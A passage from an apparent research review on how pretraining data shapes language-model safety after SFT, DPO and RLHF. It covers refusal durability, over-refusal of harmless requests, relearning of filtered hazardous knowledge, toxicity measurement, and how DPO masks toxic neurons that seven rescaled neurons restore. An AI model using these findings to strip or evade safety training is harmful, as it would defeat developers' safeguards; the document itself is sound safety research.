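DPO changed the weights of both models by almost exactly the same amount, and both learned the preferences about equally well, so the safety-text model did not keep its refusals by resisting DPO in general. Lu and colleagues did not find a mechanism that explains the difference in refusals.

The refusal rates after SFT may have been too coarse a measure. The researchers generated answers by always choosing the most probable next token, so a model for which refusing was only slightly more probable than answering would get the same score as one for which it was much more probable. A small amount of further training would be enough to change the first model's answer. If the measure was too coarse, comparing the probabilities of refusing might have revealed the difference before any further training.

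Mathematics and the second selection of web pages gave no protection. Writing about how AI should behave gave little overall, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, which suggests that the model wasn't simply memorising refusal phrases. But synthetic educational text, which has no obvious connection to safety, gave partial protection. After DPO, that model's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety-text model's. Three runs per model are too few to establish that the two kinds of text work equally well, but the result weakens the claim that only text about harm gives protection.

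This result also complicates the idea that models revert to what they learned in pretraining. These models learned to refuse during SFT, and the last 500 million tokens affected how well that behavior persisted. Further training did not restore a refusal habit that the safety text had created by itself.

### Order and dose

Lu and colleagues tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two more models on the same safety text and ordinary web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first, which was no better than with web text alone. Another 500 million tokens of ordinary text was evidently enough to undo the protection.

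This result is hard to reconcile with the linear theory of Feng and colleagues. In that theory, ordinary pretraining text does not change specialised features, so features learned from the safety text should have survived later training on web text. Refusal may depend on features that ordinary text does change. Mixing a small amount of relevant text throughout pretraining, as Feng and colleagues did, may also have a different effect from presenting it in one block.

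A filter on the whole corpus changes the last part as well as the rest, so no later text restores what it removed. The order effect therefore doesn't mean that such a filter matters only at the end. The order test applies more directly to a developer who adds a block of special documents and then returns to ordinary pretraining.

Protection also weakened as the safety text became a smaller share of training. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later points in OLMo-2's pretraining, using 500 million tokens of safety or web text each time.

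| Tokens seen beforehand | Added text as a share of earlier training | Protection under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than the 8.2 points reported above because these averages include test prompts that also appear in the sources of the safety text. The second figure could easily be zero, since its standard deviation across the three runs was 4.5 points.

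In a separate check, the researchers kept the starting point at 49 billion tokens and reduced the amount of added text. Adding 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but adding 5 million gave almost none. If protection depends on safety text's share of training, a model pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3, would need about 55 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1 per cent. That is about 250 times as much distinct text as Lu and colleagues collected.

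The share may not be the whole explanation. The model that had seen 4 trillion tokens kept more of its refusals whichever text came last. Even the web-text version still refused 99.7 per cent of one set of harmful requests after DPO, which left almost no room for improvement on that set. Longer pretraining may therefore make refusals more durable in general, as well as diluting the effect of the last text.

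### When safety data starts

Sam and colleagues varied when models first saw rewritten harmful text and refusal dialogues during pretraining. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three first saw this material at the start, after 20 per cent of training, or after 60 per cent, and saw only safe text before then. The fourth saw only safe text throughout. All four then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, followed by one pass through a set of school mathematics problems.

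Timing mattered most clearly after the mathematics training. With ordinary text generation, the safest model after that training was the one that started receiving safety data 20 per cent of the way through pretraining, and early starts generally did better than later ones. Before the mathematics training, starting at 60 per cent had also looked like a good choice. Safety learned from a late start may therefore be lost more easily, although the error bars cover only variation between samples from each model, not between pretraining runs.

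A model that starts on safety data earlier also sees more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not always produce a safer model, since starting at 20 per cent often beat starting immediately. This is a good argument against quantity as the only cause, but the model that started at 60 per cent may still have done worse after the mathematics training because it had seen too little safety data.

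Their results are consistent with the finding that safety text must come last. The three models trained on safety data began receiving it at different points, but all continued to receive it until the end of pretraining, so the comparison didn't test the effect of following it with ordinary text. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer should introduce safety data fairly early and keep including it, though no study has tested both choices in the same models.

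The best starting point also depended on how the model generated text. When Sam and colleagues used the warning tags and search procedure that Maini and colleagues had developed, starting at the beginning of pretraining gave the safest output, both before and after the mathematics training. Starting early also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe text using the model's internal activations, especially with the tags. Longer training with the tags may have made them more reliable.

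*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites this work and that of Maini and colleagues as evidence that post-training has difficulty removing behaviour learned in pretraining. The mathematics test supports only a weaker claim. Its problems were not designed to remove safe behaviour, so it shows how well that behaviour survives unrelated training and provides little evidence about training that deliberately opposes it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers some support for the weaker claim, since a trained behaviour survived later training better after midtraining than after alignment SFT alone. Mixing harmless examples of the model's own output into the SFT data also helped, so part of the benefit may be achievable without changing pretraining.

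### Missing knowledge and missing dispositions

Removing a body of knowledge from the corpus has a different and often more durable effect than instilling a disposition, such as refusing a request. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about a hazardous area of science out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They compared these models with an unfiltered model and with versions of it that had extra training to suppress the same knowledge.

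Filtering and suppression both lowered scores on questions about the subject, with little effect on general knowledge. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly restored the suppressed knowledge but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier post-training methods.

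Suppression had hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering had largely kept the model from learning it. The filtered models could still use such information when a prompt supplied it, which is consistent with their lacking the facts rather than the ability to read and reason about them.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the effects of filtering out toxic and other harmful text were equally durable. They took two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one pretrained on filtered text and one on ordinary text, and measured how often each complied with harmful requests under various kinds of pressure. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other to further training on harmful examples, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance.

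Their explanation is that precise technical knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, and a model can't state a fact that it has never learned and can't work out. Toxicity and willingness to comply are general tendencies that don't depend on particular facts. A model can pick them up from many kinds of text, so removing the worst documents doesn't remove the ability to behave that way. The earlier results on filtered C4 fit this account, since the model trained with the strictest filter Welbl and colleagues tried still often wrote toxic text.

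The explanation also fits what further training has to do in each case. Missing knowledge returns only if the new data teaches it, whereas even harmless data can weaken post-training's suppression of a tendency, which may be enough to restore it.

However, the two tests differed in more than the kind of text removed. The models in the toxicity test had about a quarter as many parameters as the others and, unlike them, had been instruction-tuned. One test measured correct answers and the other measured compliance. O'Brien and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing these results, and applying both filters to otherwise identical models would test it properly.

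Filtering can also have some lasting effect on dispositions, as Tice and colleagues found when they removed most text about AI. But they measured choices only after ordinary post-training, so their study doesn't show how long the effect would last under further training.

Researchers also disagree about why filtered knowledge is slow to return. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the durability of the *Deep Ignorance* models need not come from the missing knowledge, because relearning speed also depends on a model's other properties. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it first appears.

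Filtering also does not make knowledge impossible to restore, though it can delay its return. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that training on the removed data brought back almost all of the lost ability, but that this took more resources for larger models. These models process protein sequences instead of ordinary language.

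Filtering can also remove only a modest amount of knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that a filter tested at Anthropic lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers left the effect of later fine-tuning to future work.

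### Why a model can recognise what it never learned

If filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject, the model might also fail to recognise the subject well enough to decline to discuss it. Rathi and Radford tested this with two token filters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. One filter replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, and the other let the model read those tokens without learning to predict them.

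The filtered models lost most of their medical ability. On two sets of medical exam questions, they did about as well as guessing. The filter had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Even so, the models could recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations. The classifiers did somewhat worse on small models with token filtering than on small unfiltered ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

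Rathi and Radford attribute this to unfamiliar medical vocabulary, a cue that toxic text lacks because most of its words are familiar. They explain what a filtered model can recognise, and so learn to refuse, whereas O'Brien and colleagues address what it can still produce. Both accounts imply that results from filtering a technical subject are a poor guide to the effects of filtering toxic text.

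Rathi and Radford also trained their models further on medical text to see how soon they would catch up with the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied unlearning, a method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a subject after pretraining, to an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the model with unlearning, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. How well filtering withstands further training thus depends heavily on how the filter works, and its advantage over methods applied after pretraining can be much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

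### Who would meet the difference

A difference that appears only after further training can reach users if the developer does that training before release, or if another company fine-tunes the released model and offers it to its own customers. People who use a finished assistant through its developer's website don't train it, so a masked effect that only new training would bring out might never affect them.

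For the further training, Lu and colleagues used DPO or reinforcement learning, which normally takes place before release. The two models looked the same after SFT but would have reached users with different refusal rates, so checking a model only after SFT would miss this difference. But the web-text model lost about a third of its refusals because nothing in the DPO data rewarded it for keeping them. A commercial developer would probably notice such a loss and add safety examples, which might also close the gap between the models, though none of these experiments tested that.

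The mathematics test is closer to what happens when another company adapts an open model. That company may have no interest in safety and may not test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Its customers could then encounter a difference that the original developer's tests missed. A comparison of refusal rates on harmful requests can't show how often this happens, because that depends on how companies fine-tune models and how people use them.

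A large gap in refusals may not mean a large gap in harm. Lu and colleagues used a classifier to score how harmful the answers were and found at most a weak difference between the safety-text and web-text models. An answer without a refusal can still be useless to someone with bad intentions, especially if it comes from a model with only a billion parameters.

Most people rarely make harmful requests, so they would be more likely to notice a change in how the model treats harmless ones. In the main experiment, the safety-text model also refused more harmless requests. On a set of safe or borderline requests that sound dangerous, it kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web-text model, compared with 3.1 points on AdvBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests. It also scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. The extra refusals almost disappeared when DPO used a lower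 learning rate, and the two Pythia models refused safe or borderline requests equally often. In Sam and colleagues' study, introducing safety data earlier made models slightly more willing to answer ordinary requests, perhaps because the rewritten text showed how to discuss a sensitive subject without refusing.

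## Comparing models that share a base model or share tuning data

To isolate the effect of a corpus, researchers have to pretrain at least two models, which few groups can afford at the scale of a commercial assistant. A cheaper design uses base models that other organisations have already released. Researchers tune two base models on one dataset, tune separate copies of both on a second dataset, and compare the behaviour of the four resulting models. If models with the same base behave alike whatever their tuning data, the behaviour probably comes from pretraining.

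Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call this cross-tuning. They decided against pretraining one model on several corpora because it would have taken too much compute. Their tuning runs took five days for one base model and ten for the other, on four GPUs.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. A person shows the framing effect, for example, by preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. To measure a bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, they asked the model what share of resources to allocate to a project, and in the triggering version they first asked whether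 the share would be more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and positive scores mean a bias in the usual human direction.

The base models were OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. The tuning data came from Tulu 2, which consists largely of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, then tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

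A single run could have given the wrong direction for status quo bias. When OLMo was tuned on Tulu 2 data, the score for this bias was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in the three runs, while accuracy on MMLU stayed within about one point. Even the averages over three runs correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and grouped the points either by base model or by tuning data. One measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score. For each model it is

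(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The table gives the averages. The last row shows an algorithm, k-means, that sorted the models into two groups without knowing how anyone had trained them.

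| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per test scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per test scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model fitted better than grouping by tuning data in every comparison. It also scored better on two other measures. With one score per bias, the Calinski-Harabasz index (higher is better) was 2.75 for base models and 1.65 for tuning data, and the Davies-Bouldin index (lower is better) was 2.04 for base models and 2.65 for tuning data. The groups the algorithm formed from the scenario scores matched the base models with two exceptions.

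The groups still overlap heavily. With one score per bias, two models with the same base were on average about 11 per cent closer than two with different bases. Sharing tuning data brought models about 4 per cent closer. Tuning data had a detectable effect of its own, since grouping models by it did better than at least 95 per cent of random groupings on the scenario scores. The base model therefore had more influence than the tuning data, but did not fully determine the pattern of biases.

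Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, shows the base model's contribution more clearly. On one measure, the untuned OLMo scored 0.04 and the untuned T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. After tuning, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it. OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu 2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 with Tulu 2 and 0.10 with Flan. The choice of base model determined whether tuning raised or lowered the score, even though a test of the two base models would have found no difference. This case is atypical because the researchers chose this bias after seeing that the developers' own versions of the two models differed on it.

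The experiment may have overstated the base model's influence, because two resource-saving choices could have limited how much tuning changed the models. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

The comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral, two other open models with 7 billion parameters, addresses the first problem. Other developers had already tuned all the weights of these models on Tulu 2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The base model again predicted the pattern of bias better than the tuning data did. But the comparison included only six models, three for each base. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random grouping would match the true one 10 per cent of the time, and no result could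 have reached the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Whether pretraining appears to matter more than tuning also depends on which base models and tuning datasets researchers compare. Tulu 2 and Flan are general-purpose datasets, and neither was designed to make a model resist framing or anchoring. Data designed to do that might change the scores more than a different base model would. The experiment swapped only supervised tuning data, so it doesn't show how RLHF would affect the same biases.

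### Reward models that start with different preferences

Developers usually build the reward model for RLHF by further training an existing language model on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of that language model affects what the reward model favours. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the scores for possible one-word answers.

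Ten leading open reward models scored words differently depending on their base model. Those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma models did so for words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "family". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing instead of the best, so the models weren't simply giving higher scores to more familiar words.

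Those ten models came from several developers who used different data. For a controlled comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

Using more data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. The researchers also trained with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. That is a realistic amount for a developer, since Olmo 3 used about twice as many for DPO. But a reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both of the others after training on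 100,000 pairs.

Other researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on more than 630,000 preference pairs, and the models still differed strikingly. The training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. The number of pairs needed to overcome an inherited preference therefore seems to depend on both the base model and the training method.

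All the controlled experiments started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already tuned as assistants. That tuning could have produced the gap, so Christian and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the base models assigned to the same words, and they found the same pattern. The gap therefore existed before the companies' tuning and survived it, along with some or all of the later preference training.

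A base model can affect the result of RLHF in two ways. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the assistant close to it, and a reward model built on the same base may give higher scores to answers that the base was already more likely to produce. Christian and colleagues did not use their reward models to train assistants, and they tested one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, whereas reward models normally compare long answers. It is therefore unknown how much of the difference would reach users.

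### Base models differ in more than their text

In both studies, "pretraining" covers everything that went into the base model. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture, and T5 was trained mainly to fill gaps in text instead of continuing it. Llama and Gemma use different tokenizers, and their developers made many other training choices separately. A base model may also have gone through midtraining on instruction data, in which case part of its behaviour would come from something close to post-training.

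A difference that persists under identical tuning data could come from any of these. Swapping base models can trace the difference to the base model, but not to particular documents. Experiments that change only the corpus can do that. This limitation hardly matters to a developer choosing between Llama and Gemma, who will get the whole base model either way. The comparison is much less informative for a developer deciding whether to filter toxic web pages, because swapping base models changes far more than a filter would.

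### Toxicity before and after tuning

Some researchers test a single base model before and after post-training, which shows only how much tuning changed its behaviour. Published results for toxicity range from an almost complete change to hardly any.

Meta reported the largest change, in *Llama 2* (2023). The company had left toxic text in the pretraining corpus because it wanted base models that could also classify hate speech, and because it worried that filtering might remove text about some demographic groups. It also expected unfiltered models to need fewer examples in safety tuning. A classifier gave only about 0.2 per cent of the English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, but it scored each line and averaged the results, so a long page with a few abusive lines would usually have scored below 0.5.

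Before tuning, between 21 and 26 per cent of the models' outputs on ToxiGen prompts were toxic, depending on model size. Meta then trained the models on examples of safe answers and used RLHF with a separate reward model for safety. It also had them answer difficult prompts with an instruction to be safe, then trained them to give the same answers without the instruction. After tuning, between 0.00 and 0.02 per cent of their outputs were toxic.

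The 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and MPT, another open model, scored almost the same on the ToxiGen toxicity test, at 21 and 22 per cent. After each developer's own tuning, Llama 2 scored 0 and MPT 16 per cent, which suggests that much depends on the tuning. Meta had left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining corpus, so a model can score almost zero without filtering. Meta published no results for a filtered version, so the scores can't confirm its belief that leaving the text in made safety tuning easier.

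Preference training doesn't automatically reduce toxicity. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested Pythia models of three sizes and the original Llama 7B before tuning, after SFT, and after either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. They tuned the models on Anthropic's public set of about 100,000 preference comparisons, which covers general helpfulness and harmlessness. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after preference training, so the net change was negligible.

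Their explanation is that some of the preferred answers were themselves toxic. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 5.7 per cent of the preferred answers and 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones. SFT taught the models to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, and the later stage taught them to favour the less toxic answer in most pairs. The tuning was strong enough to change behaviour, since the models' rate of agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent.

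Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, found high rates of toxic output even in models that large companies had tuned. They gave four models 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen and scored the outputs with Perspective. The share of toxic outputs was 33.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, 37.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, 38.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 39.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Further DPO aimed directly at toxicity, in which the models learned to prefer their own non-toxic rewrites, lowered these rates but still left them between 8 and 22 per cent.

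The models wrote abuse even though they could recognise it. When Zhang and colleagues asked the tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify ToxiGen passages, its AUC was 99.5, compared with 73.4 for the base model. Some of that gain may come from the tuned model being better at following the instruction to answer with a 1 or a 0.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Meta's rates are near zero and these are much higher partly because the models differ, but the same model can also score very differently on different tests. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested two of the same models with 2,400 other prompts, most of them from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

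| Model | Test | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen, in *Llama 2* | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixed prompts, Hawkins and colleagues | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixed prompts, Hawkins and colleagues | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ToxiGen, Zhang and colleagues | not tested | 39.5% |

The choice of prompts accounts for some of this. Many of the ToxiGen prompts that Zhang and colleagues used are lists of hateful statements about a group, which the model has to continue. The same Llama 3.2 3B produced toxic output 34 per cent of the time on ToxiGen but 9 per cent of the time on prompts from ParaDetox, a different collection of toxic text. The prompts also mattered in Hawkins and colleagues' test, where Meta's tuning cut Llama 2's rate of toxic output from 15.2 to 7.8 per cent on severely toxic prompts but raised it slightly, from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent,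 on randomly chosen ones.

The format of a prompt may matter as much as its subject. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the tuned model continues a list of hateful statements, as a base model would, instead of replying to a user. A chat model learns to refuse within a conversation, so a test that omits the usual conversation markers could bypass much of its post-training.

Studies also differ in the temperature they use to generate text, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Hawkins and colleagues set it to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable token, and Meta set it to 0.1. At these settings, abuse rarely appears unless it is the model's most likely response. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1, so less likely responses also appear.

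The results also depend on the classifier. Hawkins and colleagues used one designed to detect abuse directed at characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. Perspective also counts insults unrelated to any group, so it can flag text that the other classifier would not.

Finally, some studies score a model on its worst answer to each prompt. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju generated five continuations of each prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score in each set, whereas *RealToxicityPrompts* uses 25 continuations. If each answer independently has a 10 per cent chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic answer is 41 per cent in five attempts and 93 per cent in 25. Halving the chance per answer to 5 per cent lowers the figure for 25 attempts only to 72 per cent. Scoring the worst answer can therefore make a large improvement look small, which may partly explain why Li, Krishna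 and Lakkaraju found so little change.

Because of these differences, toxicity rates from separate studies are weak evidence of which model is more toxic. Comparisons within a study are safer, but when each company tunes its own base model, the effects of pretraining and tuning are hard to separate. Hawkins and colleagues tested two Llama models and two Gemma models. Both Llama models had higher rates than both Gemma models before tuning (9.2 and 7.8 per cent, against 6.6 and 5.0) and afterwards (6.3 and 4.1 per cent, against 0.6 and 1.1).

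Google's tuning cut the odds of toxic output about twelvefold for Gemma 2 2B, while Meta's cut them by a third for Llama 2 7B. The difference between the tuned models may therefore reflect more effective tuning by Google, although it looks like a base-model difference that survived post-training.

Hawkins and colleagues then trained all the tuned models further on the same 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, which were not meant to contain toxic text. Gemma 2 2B's toxicity rate rose from 0.6 to 6.0 per cent, close to its rate before Google's tuning. The older Gemma 2B rose from 1.1 to 8.8 per cent, well above its original 5.0, so further training did not simply restore the base model's behaviour. The Llama models reached 5.8 and 7.3 per cent, so neither family now ranked wholly below the other. But each model was still affected by its own company's earlier tuning, so the results don't show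 what the base models contributed.

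## Why alignment training can preserve, hide or strengthen pretraining patterns

Post-training has left some corpus effects in place, hidden or removed others, and reversed a few. A short calculation gives a baseline for judging these results by showing what would happen to a corpus effect if RLHF optimized its objective exactly.

### What the RLHF objective does to the odds

RLHF rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y, p(y) the same probability for the tuned model, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

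Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)],

where each sum runs over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best p, define a new distribution

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this says that r(y) = β log[q(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting that in place of the reward turns the objective into

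β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is β times the divergence between p and q, so the objective is highest when p equals q. The ideal tuned model therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

When we compare two answers, a and b, the scaling factor Z cancels:

p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

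Tuning multiplies the base model's odds of giving one answer rather than another by a factor that depends only on the two answers' rewards and β. Two models trained on different corpora but tuned with the same rewards and β have the same factor, so the odds ratio between them does not change. The table shows this for base models that write toxic text 40 and 20 per cent of the time, assuming that the reward depends only on whether an answer is toxic.

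| How much lower toxic answers score | Odds of toxic text divided by | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lower | 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.67 |
| 3β | 20 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 2.0 points | 2.67 |
| 6β | 400 | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.1 points | 2.67 |

The corpus effect nearly vanishes in percentage points but persists in full in the odds. The formula rules out override, although the small difference in percentage points could easily look like it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for this kind of objective, the optimum gives a non-zero probability to every answer the starting model could have given.

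In theory, DPO has the same optimum if its preference pairs cover the possible answers well enough. SFT has a different optimum, which is to reproduce the example answers, because it has neither a reward nor a penalty. RLHF and DPO usually start from a model that has already gone through SFT, so p₀ normally describes that model and not the base model.

### Checking the formula against measured rates

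Tice and colleagues measured how often their models chose misaligned actions before and after SFT and DPO. The fairest comparison is between the base-model test, which began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", and the tuned-model test with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant". Post-training multiplied the unfiltered model's odds of a misaligned choice by 0.86. If the formula held, post-training would have multiplied every other model's odds by the same factor.

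| Pretraining corpus | Base model | Predicted after tuning | Measured after tuning | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | – | 41.0% | 0.86 |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.8% | 31.4% | 1.02 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 8.0% | 12.4% | 1.40 |
| Good examples after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.8% | 14.4% | about 19 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 47.0% | 26.8% | 0.35 |
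| Bad examples after midtraining | 73.5% | 70.5% | 47.5% | 0.33 |

The prediction is fairly good for the filtered model. Its odds ratio relative to the unfiltered model fell from 1.8 to 1.5, and differences between prompts could account for a change that small. They are a less likely explanation for the drop from 8.0 to 4.9 with good examples throughout pretraining. On the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, that odds ratio fell from 10.5 to 6.0. The formula is far off for documents added after midtraining.

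Except in the model with bad examples throughout, post-training raised the lowest rates and lowered the highest, making the models more alike than the formula predicts. SFT could do this because it trains every model to give the same example answers. If it ran until the models reproduced those answers perfectly, it would erase every corpus effect on similar prompts. The late documents may also have changed the base models only shallowly, so that SFT on millions of other conversations could easily undo the change.

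This is a limited test of the formula because the tuning data didn't target misaligned choices, and the unfiltered model's rate of making them hardly changed. The test format also switched from text completion to conversation. A better test would use preference pairs that target the behaviour, and measure the models in the same format after SFT and again after DPO.

### How a corpus effect can reverse

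Multiplying two odds by the same positive number can't change which is larger, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must fail whenever alignment training reverses which of two models has the higher odds. That happened when the model pretrained on 4chan text became less toxic than the clean model after DPO, and when the model with bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one.

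The assumption that all toxic answers earn the same reward is the easiest to doubt. The formula applies to individual answers, but researchers measure whole categories, which can contain answers with very different rewards. Suppose one model produces crude abuse 30 per cent of the time and veiled insults 10 per cent of the time, while another produces veiled insults 20 per cent of the time and no crude abuse. If crude abuse scores 4β below a harmless answer and a veiled insult scores β below it, ideal tuning would leave the models producing toxic text 6.6 and 8.4 per cent of the time, respectively. The model that was twice as toxic is now the less toxic one, even though the odds of each kind of answer changed as the formula predicts. Something similar could have happened with the 4chan models if the added text mainly taught them crude slurs. Sorting their toxic output by type would test this.

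The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum and can set the probability of every answer separately. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and each step changes weights that affect many answers at once. The same data can therefore change one model more than another. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the 4chan result to a difference of this kind, arguing that toxicity is easier to suppress when a model represents it more distinctly.

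If reversal comes from a mix of crude and veiled abuse, it should persist however long training continues with the same penalty. If it comes from one model learning faster, the gap should close as the slower model catches up. No published experiment has followed such a pair of models for long enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Inside a model tuned against toxicity

The formula describes what a model produces, not how tuning changes the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of that change in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which studied the neurons of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each neuron has two sets of weights. One determines which internal states activate the neuron, and the other determines what the neuron then adds to the model's state. This addition makes some tokens more probable, and for some neurons those tokens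 are insults and obscenities.

To find such neurons, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones and looked for neurons whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. These neurons evidently promote toxic text, since subtracting the output of just one of them from the model's final state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

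They then trained the model with DPO to prefer ordinary continuations to toxic ones. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the neurons that promote toxic words. Those neurons remained but activated less often, because DPO had made many tiny changes in earlier layers that together shifted the model's internal state away from the region that activates them.

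The researchers undid DPO's effect by making seven toxic neurons ten times as sensitive. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, almost exactly its value before DPO, with no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They suggest the KL penalty explains why DPO made small changes throughout the model instead of removing the toxic neurons.

This is good evidence that tuning can suppress a pretrained behaviour without removing the mechanism that produces it. The tiny change in the weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because short fine-tuning usually changes weights very little, whatever it teaches. Making toxic neurons ten times as sensitive would presumably also make an untuned model more toxic, so the close match between 0.453 and 0.458 may be partly luck. Because the study used only one pretraining corpus, it shows how masking could work, but not that models pretrained on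 different corpora would still differ internally after tuning.

Later work disputes how much the toxic neurons contribute. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) repeated the analysis on several models by giving the toxic neurons in each untuned model the activations they had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore come from other neurons, so describing DPO as a bypass around a few toxic neurons is at best incomplete.

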